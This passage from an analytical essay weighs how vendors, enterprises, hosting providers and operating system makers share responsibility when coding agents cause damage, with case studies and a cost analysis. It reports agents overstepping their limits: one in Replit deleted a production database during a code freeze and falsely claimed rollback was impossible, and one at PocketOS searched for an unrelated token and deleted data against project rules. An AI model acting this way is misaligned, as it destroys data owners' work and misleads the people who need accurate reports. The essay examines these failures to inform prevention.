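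These changes would probably have closed the route into Capital One, though the excessive permissions would have remained. But AWS left the old version on by default and described it as "fully secure", so customers who wanted the protection had to turn the old version off themselves. AWS kept it partly because some customers had programs that relied on it, and gave customers a way to count how many requests still used the old version before they switched.

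Few customers switched quickly. *State of AWS Security*, an early survey by the cloud monitoring company Datadog, found that 93% of EC2 servers still did not require the new version. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 32% required it in 2024, and *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that one in two servers did. By then AWS had begun to change the default. *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (AWS, 2023) announced that from mid-2024, more than four years after AWS had the fix, newly released types of server would use only the new version unless the customer chose otherwise.

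### Unsafe defaults and shared fate

Wyden had made the main criticism of the shared-responsibility model in an earlier letter to Amazon. In a passage quoted by GeekWire, he wrote that when several organisations make similar configuration errors, "it is time to ask whether the underlying technology needs ...". Otherwise, a provider can ship a risky default, list the safer setting among the customer's duties, and blame each customer for not finding it.

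More recent evidence also suggests that most customers keep the default settings. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's AI services on Azure come with long-lived keys already created, and that 97% of organisations using them leave this unchanged. Only 17% of organisations using Amazon's Bedrock, a similar service, use its long-lived keys. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first counts available keys and the second counts keys in use. Still, Microsoft protected its customers against SSRF years before Amazon did, so general carelessness among Microsoft's customers is unlikely to explain the difference.

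Anthropic could apply AWS's argument to Claude Code's sandbox. If an unsandboxed agent wiped a folder, Anthropic could correctly point out that the customer had never turned the sandbox on. That would show that the customer could have prevented the loss, but not that it was reasonable to leave the choice to customers. Vendors hesitate to make defaults stricter, as AWS's slow switch shows, because the change can break work that customers depend on. They could avoid much of this trouble by changing the default for new installations first.

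Google proposes an alternative it calls shared fate. It argues that the usual model requires customers to understand every service in depth, even though each has its own settings and the products keep changing. It adds that most cloud breaches result from misconfiguration, and that the usual model leaves unclear who does what during an incident. Under shared fate, Google supplies ready-made configurations with its recommended security settings already on, and its own teams maintain and test many of them. Google also works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz. Customers can measure their security with Google's tools and send the results to the insurers for a quote.

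Shared fate is mainly a better way to divide the work of prevention. Its ready-made configurations remove work that customers often get wrong, so *Google Cloud Security*, a guide by the security company Intruder, is too harsh on them when it dismisses shared fate as "just an assertion that they intend to take security seriously". The criticism is fairer when applied to the name, because customers still have to secure their data and access, insurers cover the losses that customers insure, and Google describes no payment of its own when a customer suffers a breach. A customer's breach affects Google only through its reputation and sales.

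### Versions of the model for AI agents

Microsoft published a shared-responsibility model for AI in 2024, with layers for the AI platform, the application and the way people use it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), builds on such three-layer models but says they don't address the boundaries of agents. It also notes that AWS had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

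CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes a cycle after accidents in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limits. To end these arguments, CoSAI proposes giving every component exactly one accountable party.

| Party | Main duties under CoSAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Provider of the agent platform | Secure the framework and its sandbox; take primary responsibility for safety controls when the agent uses tools |
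| Application developer (the company that builds the product) | Support those controls; check inputs and outputs; build a way for people to stop the agent |
| Model provider | Test the model's safety; publish its limitations and known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Isolate customers from each other; supply the means to control access |
| Organisation that uses the agent | Classify its data; set the agent's boundaries; decide when people should intervene |
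| Individual user | Follow the rules for use; report problems |

CoSAI therefore makes the companies behind the product responsible for much of the containment, and asks far less of individual users than of any other party. In Claude Code, Anthropic fills the first three roles. When a product combines one company's model with another's harness, different companies fill those roles, and CoSAI is less clear about who is responsible. Its description of the roles gives the platform provider primary responsibility for controls on tools, but a later table makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems" and gives the platform provider only a supporting part.

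Accountability also shifts with the agent's autonomy, which CoSAI grades from L0 to L5. At L0 and L1, a person starts every action, so the user or organisation is accountable. At L2 and L3, where a person approves plans or watches the work, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the application developer and the platform provider share accountability, which is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule that exactly one party is accountable. The organisation still has to define the agent's boundaries.

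For auto mode, this fits the principle that the duty to prevent a bad action should go with the power to approve it. It fits badly for bypass mode, where the agent has a great deal of autonomy because the user removed the vendor's checks. A literal reading of CoSAI's scale would then make the vendor more accountable. The scale would work better if it also accounted for who raised the autonomy.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that sets security standards for cloud services, has divided 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, application provider, AI customer, and a provider that combines services from others. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) maps these existing duties onto a ten-layer description of an agent system. It also adds the role of Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the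 agent does and cannot delegate that accountability, even when the agent hands work to other agents.

The two approaches can coexist if they serve different purposes. CoSAI mostly divides the work of prevention, while a single owner gives an injured customer or a regulator somebody to approach. But if that owner is the company that deployed the agent, non-delegable accountability could become a better-presented version of AWS's reply to the senators. The deploying company would answer for every failure despite the vendor's nominal duties.

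AI companies accept the general idea. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, calls securing agents "a shared responsibility". The phrase doesn't specify who must do what. CoSAI has a more detailed version and acknowledges its limits. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, and tells organisations to settle remedies with their vendors.

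### A duty matrix for coding agents

CoSAI lists Claude and GitHub Copilot as finished software, for which the provider runs every technical layer. This classification suits an agent on the vendor's own machines but not one on a laptop, where the vendor supplies the program but the developer's account and the employer's network determine much of what the agent can reach. A company can also write its own harness and rent only the model.

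The matrix below follows two rules. Each party secures the layers it runs, as in the cloud, and is responsible for the defaults it chooses, a lesson from the metadata service. A developer working alone takes on the enterprise's duties.

| Layer | Local tool on a laptop | Agent hosted by the vendor | Enterprise's own harness on a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Vendor | Vendor | Model maker |
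| Permission prompts | Vendor makes them clear; developer answers them | Vendor makes them clear; developer answers them and reviews the finished work | Enterprise designs them; its developers answer them |
| Checking model | Vendor answers for its accuracy; enterprise describes its own systems | Vendor answers for its accuracy; enterprise describes its own systems | Enterprise, even if it rents the checking model |
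| Operating system sandbox | Vendor builds it in and turns it on; operating system maker maintains the mechanism | Vendor | Enterprise |
| Containers and virtual machines | Enterprise | Vendor | Enterprise |
| Network limits | Vendor starts with the network closed; enterprise opens chosen destinations | Vendor enforces the list; enterprise chooses it | Enterprise |
| Scoped credentials | Enterprise | Enterprise issues them; vendor keeps them out of the agent's reach | Enterprise |
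| Backups | Enterprise | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| The deleted database | Enterprise failed on the token and backups; vendor failed if its checking model allowed the search for tokens | The same, but only if the token was in the shared repository and the network was open | Enterprise failed on nearly every layer; model maker on restraint |

In the laptop column, either company could have stopped the chain of events. Auto mode's default rules cover searches for usable tokens, so a vendor with such a rule should be responsible for a search that its checking model allowed. The booking company should be responsible for a token that could delete both the database and its backups. If the developer had chosen bypass mode, the vendor would be less responsible, and the booking company would have to explain why its settings allowed that mode near production.

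A hosted agent usually starts from the shared code repository, so a token that existed only in the developer's own folder would not reach the vendor's machine, and the database would survive. If somebody had saved the token to the repository, the outcome would depend on whether the agent could reach the cloud provider's administrative address. The vendor could block that address until the customer asked for access, but the booking company probably would ask.

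If the booking company used its own harness, it would have built the part that runs the commands, so it would also have to build the sandbox and the checks. The model maker would still owe the company honest figures on how often the model exceeds its instructions, because the company could not choose sensible limits without them. Even if the model made the same mistake as in the laptop case, most of the duty to stop it would have moved to the company.

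The enterprise is responsible for credentials and backups in all three columns, just as the customer is responsible for data and access throughout the cloud model. Many customers do this badly. Datadog found that 30% of the AWS user accounts it examined in 2026 had access keys more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023, so a forgotten token like the booking company's would be quite ordinary. Only 55% of organisations restricted which accounts or networks could use their AWS resources, though that was up from 40% a year earlier.

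A vendor could borrow from shared fate by helping the enterprise find those old keys, which a table assigning responsibility cannot do. Before the first session in a project, its harness could run an existing program that searches code for exposed secrets and show the user what it found. The harness could also come with a tested configuration for projects that touch production. The enterprise would still have to cancel the token, but it would at least know the token existed.

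### Where the analogy fails

Cloud servers carry out requests that someone else chooses, as they did for the attacker at Capital One. When a coding agent deletes a database, the decision comes from the vendor's model as it responds to the customer's request and files, so the behaviour doesn't clearly belong to either the product or the customer's input. A customer can follow every recommendation and still lose data because the model misread a task. Publishing the model's known weaknesses, as CoSAI asks, helps customers prepare but doesn't prevent harm by itself. The vendor therefore needs a duty that cloud providers mostly don't have, to limit the harm from its product's own decisions.

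None of CoSAI's eight roles covers Microsoft or Apple as makers of operating systems. In the cloud, the customer runs and updates the operating system on EC2, and AWS does so on S3. On a Mac, the vendor and the enterprise can both do their part and still depend on Apple. If Apple withdrew the old tool behind the Mac sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, neither the vendor nor the enterprise could repair it, and nobody in CoSAI's framework would have a duty to replace it.

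Third parties have no say in how a company and its vendor divide their duties. People who had applied for Capital One's credit cards sued both the bank and AWS despite the division between them. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024) describes a similar negligence claim by consumers against Accellion, which supplied a file transfer program. The court refused to dismiss the claim but had not yet decided whether Accellion was liable. The booking company and its vendor can use a matrix to settle who does what before an accident, but the clinics' patients have not agreed to let it limit whom they may sue.

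## Who could have prevented past incidents

Real accidents test a division of duties better than invented cases do, because the facts don't always fit the scheme and the parties disagree about what happened. In three well-documented incidents, a coding agent deleted part of a production system during ordinary work. OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but this happened during OpenAI's own testing, not a customer's work.

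### Replit, July 2025

Replit provides both a coding agent and the online service where customers build and run their programs. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, used the agent in a 12-day experiment in building an application. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing.

Lemkin published the agent's replies. In the screenshots described by SFist (2025), the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". It also falsely told him that a rollback was impossible. In a later post, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually.

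The false statement about the rollback matters more than the apology, because a user who believed the data was gone might have stopped trying to recover it. The word "panicked" is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model's explanation of its own action is also generated text. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested agents that ran on small open-weight models. In at least a fifth of the harmful trials, the user would have had no usable report of the damage, usually because the agent reached its 15-turn limit before writing one.

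Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. He also said Replit had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Fortune lists three safeguards that followed: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode for discussing changes with the agent without risk to live code.

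Replit had the most chances to prevent the deletion. It supplied the agent and hosted the database, so it controlled access and backups, which the customer would normally manage. An agent doing development work had no need to change production during a freeze, and Replit could have blocked that access without knowing anything about Lemkin's business. It began blocking it within days of his complaint.

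Lemkin was both the enterprise and the individual developer. He stated a limit in advance, which individuals seem to do best, but the freeze was only text that the model was supposed to obey. He could have kept valuable data out of the experiment or exported a copy. The Stack, which was more sceptical of him, quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback includes database changes, so he could also have checked the agent's claim. An operating system maker could have done very little, because the agent sent a valid request to a database it had permission to change.

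### Amazon's Kiro agent, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes without oversight, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The AWS outage that followed lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* says the Financial Times report relied on four sources. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had operator-level permissions, with no mandatory peer review.

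Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The engineer's role, or set of permissions, was broader than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

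Both explanations can be true, since the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Kiro's plan would have failed with an error message if its role had been narrower. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment by hand, but might well have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon didn't discuss in its statement how likely a person would have been to make Kiro's choice, which a company needs to know before it gives an agent an engineer's permissions.

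The Financial Times reported at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim about a second one "entirely false".

Neither side is neutral. Amazon earns subscription fees from Kiro and had set its own staff a target of 80 percent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so it was more convenient for Amazon to blame a misconfigured role than a reckless product. AWS had similarly blamed the customer's settings after the Capital One breach, but in this case Amazon was the customer. The newspaper's sources were employees whose motives outsiders cannot judge. One of them, quoted by The Stack, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

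Amazon was the vendor, the enterprise and the cloud provider at once. As the enterprise, it could have narrowed the role's permissions and required a second approver. It says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents.

The vendor's share is harder to judge. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. If so, somebody probably either approved the deletion or had allowed Kiro to act without asking, but Amazon didn't specify which in its statement. An engineer who approved a clear request to delete the environment had the last chance to stop it. If the request was vague, or company settings had removed it, more of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the prompt or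 chose the settings. A limit in the engineer's operating system would have helped only if it blocked access to the cloud service the engineer was trying to repair.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a hosting provider. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database. The invented clinic case closely resembles this one, except that PocketOS got its data back.

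PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when a credential didn't match. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage volumes. One command deleted the production volume and the backups stored in it. Crane writes that this took nine seconds and that the newest usable backup was three months old.

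*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, agrees on the main facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to send a valid request to delete the volume to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to a service. Railway carried out the request immediately. A customer who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

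The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane says every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admits that its token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Even a project token might not have protected PocketOS, because managing domains for the live product requires access to the live project. Crane also complained that tokens could not be limited to one kind of operation.

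According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane wrote his post, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

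**Cursor and Anthropic.** Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop actions that might destroy production environments. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", so even a simple filter could have caught it during a staging task. A rule against using credentials the user had not supplied would have stopped the agent earlier. Anthropic could have trained its model to ask before using such credentials or running the command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company. Crane doesn't say whether the agent was working without permission prompts, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to Cursor and how much to PocketOS's settings.

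**Operating system makers** (Apple, Microsoft or a Linux distribution) could have helped only if the token was in a folder the agent had no reason to read. In that case, a sandbox limited to the project would have hidden it. Crane calls the file that held the token unrelated to the task but doesn't say where it was.

**PocketOS** could have cancelled the token after setting up the domains and kept a recent copy of the database with another provider. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane himself. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do and Railway gave no warning, which is a fair answer. His answer about backups is weaker, because Railway's documentation described the risk.

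**The individual developer** had written safety rules for the project, and the agent broke them. When Crane asked why, the agent replied it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A permission prompt might have prevented the deletion, because deleting a volume is a surprising way to fix a mismatched credential. But as in the invented case, the prompt would have shown only the volume's identifier, so the developer would have had to refuse on suspicion alone.

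An experiment by Kaya and colleagues suggests that the search for another credential was not a one-off. They gave agents restricted database accounts and planted an administrator's credential in a table. The agents read and used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. But when the small model Qwen3.5-9B saw the credential, it used it in 20 of 70 trials. The models were much weaker than the one at PocketOS, so the rates may not apply to that model. But restricting an agent's own account does not help much if the agent can get hold of a more powerful credential.

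### The service that received the command

Railway could have prevented the permanent loss more easily than the vendor, the operating system maker, the enterprise or the developer, because it could look up which volume an identifier referred to, while Cursor could see only the identifier. Every request to delete the volume also had to go through Railway, whether it came from a Cursor agent, another company's agent or an engineer.

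Railway also had notice of the problem. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another customer lost production data by deleting the wrong volume with the same API command. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), describes this as their own mistake in *Postgress volume lost* and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes permanently, bypassing the website's 48-hour window for undoing deletions, and offered no way to get the data back. Railway already knew how to make deletions reversible but had not done so for the API.

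By 1 May, Railway had given customers 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups and will reconsider how it presents the different tokens.

Abdelwahab attributes the old behaviour to automated deployment scripts, which rely on the API to do what they request. This is a good argument against a confirmation step, which would break many scripts and which an agent might complete by itself. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent cannot give, such as a reply to a text message. Delaying deletion is easier to add, since scripts still get their response while the data stays recoverable. The provider has to store deleted data for two more days, and some customers will need a way to erase sensitive data immediately. That exception would need stronger approval than an ordinary token, or an agent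 could use it too.

A delay doesn't prevent the interruption. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that used PocketOS, and the companies had no record of their bookings. The companies spent the day rebuilding bookings by hand, though they were not part of the arrangement between PocketOS, Cursor and Railway. With an undo button, Crane could probably have restored the data in minutes instead of waiting until Monday.

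A host's delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against an agent that deletes rows inside the database. Recovering those rows requires backups of the database itself. Kaya and colleagues ran 22 scripted mistakes, with no AI model involved, on four widely used database systems, and the minimum backup setup in the makers' documentation reversed every loss of protected records. Restricted permissions did less well in tests with live agents, clearly reducing losses on only two of eight systems, partly because most of the recommended settings still let the agent delete individual records.

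AWS also rescued a customer's data in February 2026, in a case that Kaya and colleagues summarise. A coding agent was moving DataTalks.Club's systems when it ran a command that destroys everything listed in a configuration record. The record was out of date, and the agent deleted the production database along with its automatic backups. The customer got the data back a day later from a copy that AWS's support staff held internally.

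Kaya and colleagues note that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and a layer it couldn't reach saved the data. In all three, that layer belonged to the service provider. The agent had told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and Crane waited more than a day without knowing whether Railway could recover anything. Customers shouldn't rely on a recovery they haven't arranged. The matrix of duties should therefore include the hosting provider, which can make destructive commands reversible by default and offer tokens limited to specific operations.

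| Incident | Layer that failed | Party best placed to prevent it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Credentials: an agent doing development work could change the production database | Replit, as vendor and host | Separate development and production databases, better rollback, a planning mode |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Credentials: the role was too broad, and no second person had to approve | Amazon, as the enterprise | Mandatory peer review for production access |
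| PocketOS, April 2026 | Credentials and backups: one token could delete both, with no delay | Railway for the permanent loss; PocketOS for the stored token and the lack of a separate backup | 48 hours to undo deletions through the API, and delayed deletion of backups |

The model's restraint also failed in all three cases, if the press account of Kiro is right. But the published remedies mostly changed what an agent could reach, who had to approve its work, or what people could undo. The companies could make those changes quickly and check that they worked, which is much harder when changing a model's judgement.

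### Why famous cases can mislead

Operating system makers do not appear in the table, partly because of the choice of cases. Lost production databases make news, but they are usually on remote machines, where the operating system of the developer's computer has little influence. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concern damage to files, which a sandbox can often limit. Apple and Microsoft would look more important if the cases were drawn from those reports.

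Public collections can't show how often agents fail either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents. In 92 of the records an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. People seldom publicise near misses, so these figures don't show that 95% of such failures are harmful. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or to judge how well controls work, since nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many failures stayed private.

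*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines a larger set of 547 confirmed safety failures, taken from problem reports on GitHub. The most consequential ones happened during ordinary tasks rather than through deliberate misuse, which fits the three cases here. People also choose whether to file these reports, but a report can be counted even if the person who filed it has few followers on social media.

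Most public accounts also come from one side. Crane wrote his during an emergency, when he was angry with the suppliers he was describing and had contacted lawyers. His fear that the data might be gone for good turned out to be wrong, but Railway later confirmed most of the technical details.

Later cases from 2026 are less well documented. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The article relied on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent followed links from a test folder into live files. If that is accurate, a sandbox that allowed changes only in the test folder could have prevented the loss. But SC Media UK cites TechRadar as its source, so the account remains unconfirmed.

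In October an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" and the programme director blamed a failed backup system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The article doesn't identify the agent as a coding agent.

Companies that sell containment products also collect these stories. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) introduces a series that promotes Docker's sandboxes. It is useful for finding original accounts, such as a GitHub report from a developer who lost every file he owned on his machine. A later instalment retells the Kiro outage with the engineer's exact prompt and the agent's reasoning at each step, neither of which appears in Amazon's statement.

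## Which party can prevent or insure the loss most cheaply

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began keeping deleted volumes for 48 hours, which costs it little more than two days of storage. An economist would probably call Railway the least-cost avoider of the permanent loss, meaning the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association, traces the idea to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*, in which he argued that this party should pay for the harm in some situations. Having to pay gives the party a reason to take the precaution. According to *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment*, before Calabresi and Ronald Coase wrote, people thought the only relevant economic question about accidents was how best to compensate victims.

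### The Hand formula

Under an older test, courts decide whether one particular party took enough care. Judge Learned Hand set it out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about the Anna C, a barge that sank in New York harbour. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly, and she and five other barges drifted away. She struck a tanker, and its propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her bargee, or caretaker, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

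Under Hand's test, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the size of the resulting injury (L). For example, a party facing a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss should take a $5 precaution that prevents it, because the expected loss is $10. Hand also recognised that constant attention is a burden, writing that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Much the same applies to a developer who is supposed to read every command.

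The court made the tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug pay for the collision. It split the damage from the sinking equally among them and the barge's owner, because a bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from drifting but could have saved the Anna C. A separate backup at PocketOS would likewise have reduced the loss without preventing the deletion.

When two parties can take precautions, the aim is to minimise the combined cost of their precautions and the expected loss that remains. A precaution is worth taking only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, given what the other party already does. If each party ignores the other, both may pay to prevent the same accident, or each may leave it to the other.

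In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that courts ask which party was in the best position to calculate whether a precaution was worthwhile and act on the result. This is simpler than having the court make the calculation itself. The test is harder to apply to coding agents because the vendor knows more about how often accidents happen, while the enterprise knows more about how much they would cost.

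### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Accidents with coding agents cost an average of $20 per user a year. A vendor can halve that loss by supplying a sandbox for $5 per user. An enterprise can remove 80% of the loss by narrowing its agents' credentials for $8 per user. An individual who sets up an isolated machine without help spends $300 a year, mostly the value of their time. The sandbox and the narrower credentials work independently, so the sandbox halves whatever loss remains after the credentials are narrowed.

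| Arrangement | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Vendor sandbox | $5 | $10 | $15 | $5 |
| Enterprise credential controls | $8 | $4 | $12 | $8 |
| Both | $13 | $2 | $15 | $5 |
| Individual isolation, even if it stops every accident | $300 | $0 | $300 | −$280 |

Credential controls alone give the best result where enterprises reliably apply them. Adding the sandbox would cost $5 and save only $2. This holds even if the two safeguards don't work independently, because a sandbox that stopped every remaining accident would still save only $4.

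For a developer working alone, the sandbox is the best choice. The developer has no enterprise to narrow the agent's credentials, and would lose money by spending $300 to avoid a $20 loss.

Providing a sandbox for everyone is also worth the cost if only half of enterprises apply the controls. The average loss is then $12 per user, and the sandbox prevents $6 of it for $5. It stops being worthwhile once more than 62.5% of enterprises apply the controls. Datadog's figure of 55% for one access control on AWS suggests that vendors shouldn't count on their customers to apply them.

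A vendor could do better still by turning the sandbox on by default and letting enterprises with good controls turn it off.

| If half of enterprises act | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | $4.00 | $12.00 | $16.00 |
| Sandbox for everyone | $9.00 | $6.00 | $15.00 |
| Sandbox only where credential controls are missing | $6.50 | $7.00 | $13.50 |

The last row assumes that most of the $5 is the cost of using the sandbox, such as blocked tasks and extra configuration. If most of it is the cost of building the sandbox, turning it off saves little.

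A sandbox can also weaken an enterprise's reason to act. Once the sandbox is on, credential controls cost $8 and save $8, so the company gains nothing by adding them. The total cost could then stay at $15 when $12 was possible. The vendor's default therefore works well when customers are careless, but it is a poor substitute for customers taking care themselves.

Research on AI liability tends to favour giving vendors more of the duty. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies that found AI companies are usually the least-cost avoiders, and that operators can do less to prevent losses as models become more autonomous or as the companies know more than their customers. The argument is convincing for the model's own decisions but less so for credentials, because a token without permission to delete a database protects it equally well however autonomous the agent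 is.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows the expected loss, although the example assumes that everyone does. Public incident records can't supply accident rates, but a company can still calculate how large the expected loss must be to justify a precaution. With the invented costs, either precaution alone is worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds $10 per user a year. If losing its database would cost a company $100,000, it therefore only has to judge whether the yearly chance of that loss per user is above one in 10,000. Using both precautions is worthwhile once the expected loss exceeds $50 per user a year, which is plausible for a team working close to production.

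An expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. An expected loss of $20 a year could mean a $20 loss every year or a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing $20 million. Hand's formula treats the two as equal, but a company that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason to spend more on avoiding it.

Some parties are too poor to pay for the harm they might cause. In another invented case, a harness maker with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, so under Hand's formula the company should take a $100,000 precaution that would prevent the damage. But the company can lose no more than its $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Volunteer maintainers and individual developers are in a similar position, as is the small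 booking company if the clinics' losses exceed its assets.

In principle, a vendor and an enterprise could negotiate their way to the cheapest precaution, since a customer should be willing to pay $5 for a sandbox that saves it $10. But third parties such as a clinic's patients can neither negotiate nor take precautions, so if the contract ignores their losses, both companies will spend too little on prevention.

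Adding up everyone's burdens and expected losses can also work against patients. Giving two million users a $5-a-year sandbox costs $10 million a year, which might outweigh the expected harm to the few patients an agent affects. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that courts should instead compare individuals in pairs, beginning with the person who bears the highest burden and the one who faces the highest expected loss. A patient's risk of missing treatment would then probably outweigh a user's loss of an afternoon to sandbox settings. This approach keeps small burdens on many people from outweighing a serious risk to one person, but it gives up Hand's aim of the lowest total cost.

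### Insurance as private enforcement

An insurer that covers an enterprise's accidents has its own reason to demand precautions. The Institute for Law & AI explains that lower risk lets insurers charge less and win more customers, and that every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. In 1894, for example, American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire hazards.

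Insurers can also reward precautions with lower premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, including sound backups, and that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for agents and would benefit if insurers relied on that standard.

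Discounts of that size may not cover the cost of the controls. If an insurer charged $25 per user to cover the $20 expected loss in the worked example, a 25% discount would save $6.25, less than the $8 cost of the credential controls. A 40% discount would save $10, which is enough. An insurer can avoid the problem by refusing to cover companies that lack the controls.

The evidence that cyber insurance reduces harm is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurers will pay a ransom. That problem is much smaller for an agent's own mistakes, since no criminal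 profits from them.

### What insurers exclude

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered AI accidents without having priced them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. One excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include systems that create code.

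Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies paper, proposes four policy changes meant to make insurance speed up AI adoption. Exclusions can also weaken containment. Insurers once helped shape fire codes, but an insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask whether an agent runs in a sandbox.

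Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most cyber policies are designed for security events, such as break-ins, and an agent can cause a loss using access the company gave it. Some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover an agent's costly decision if the agent acted as designed.

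The invented clinic case could fall between several policies.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
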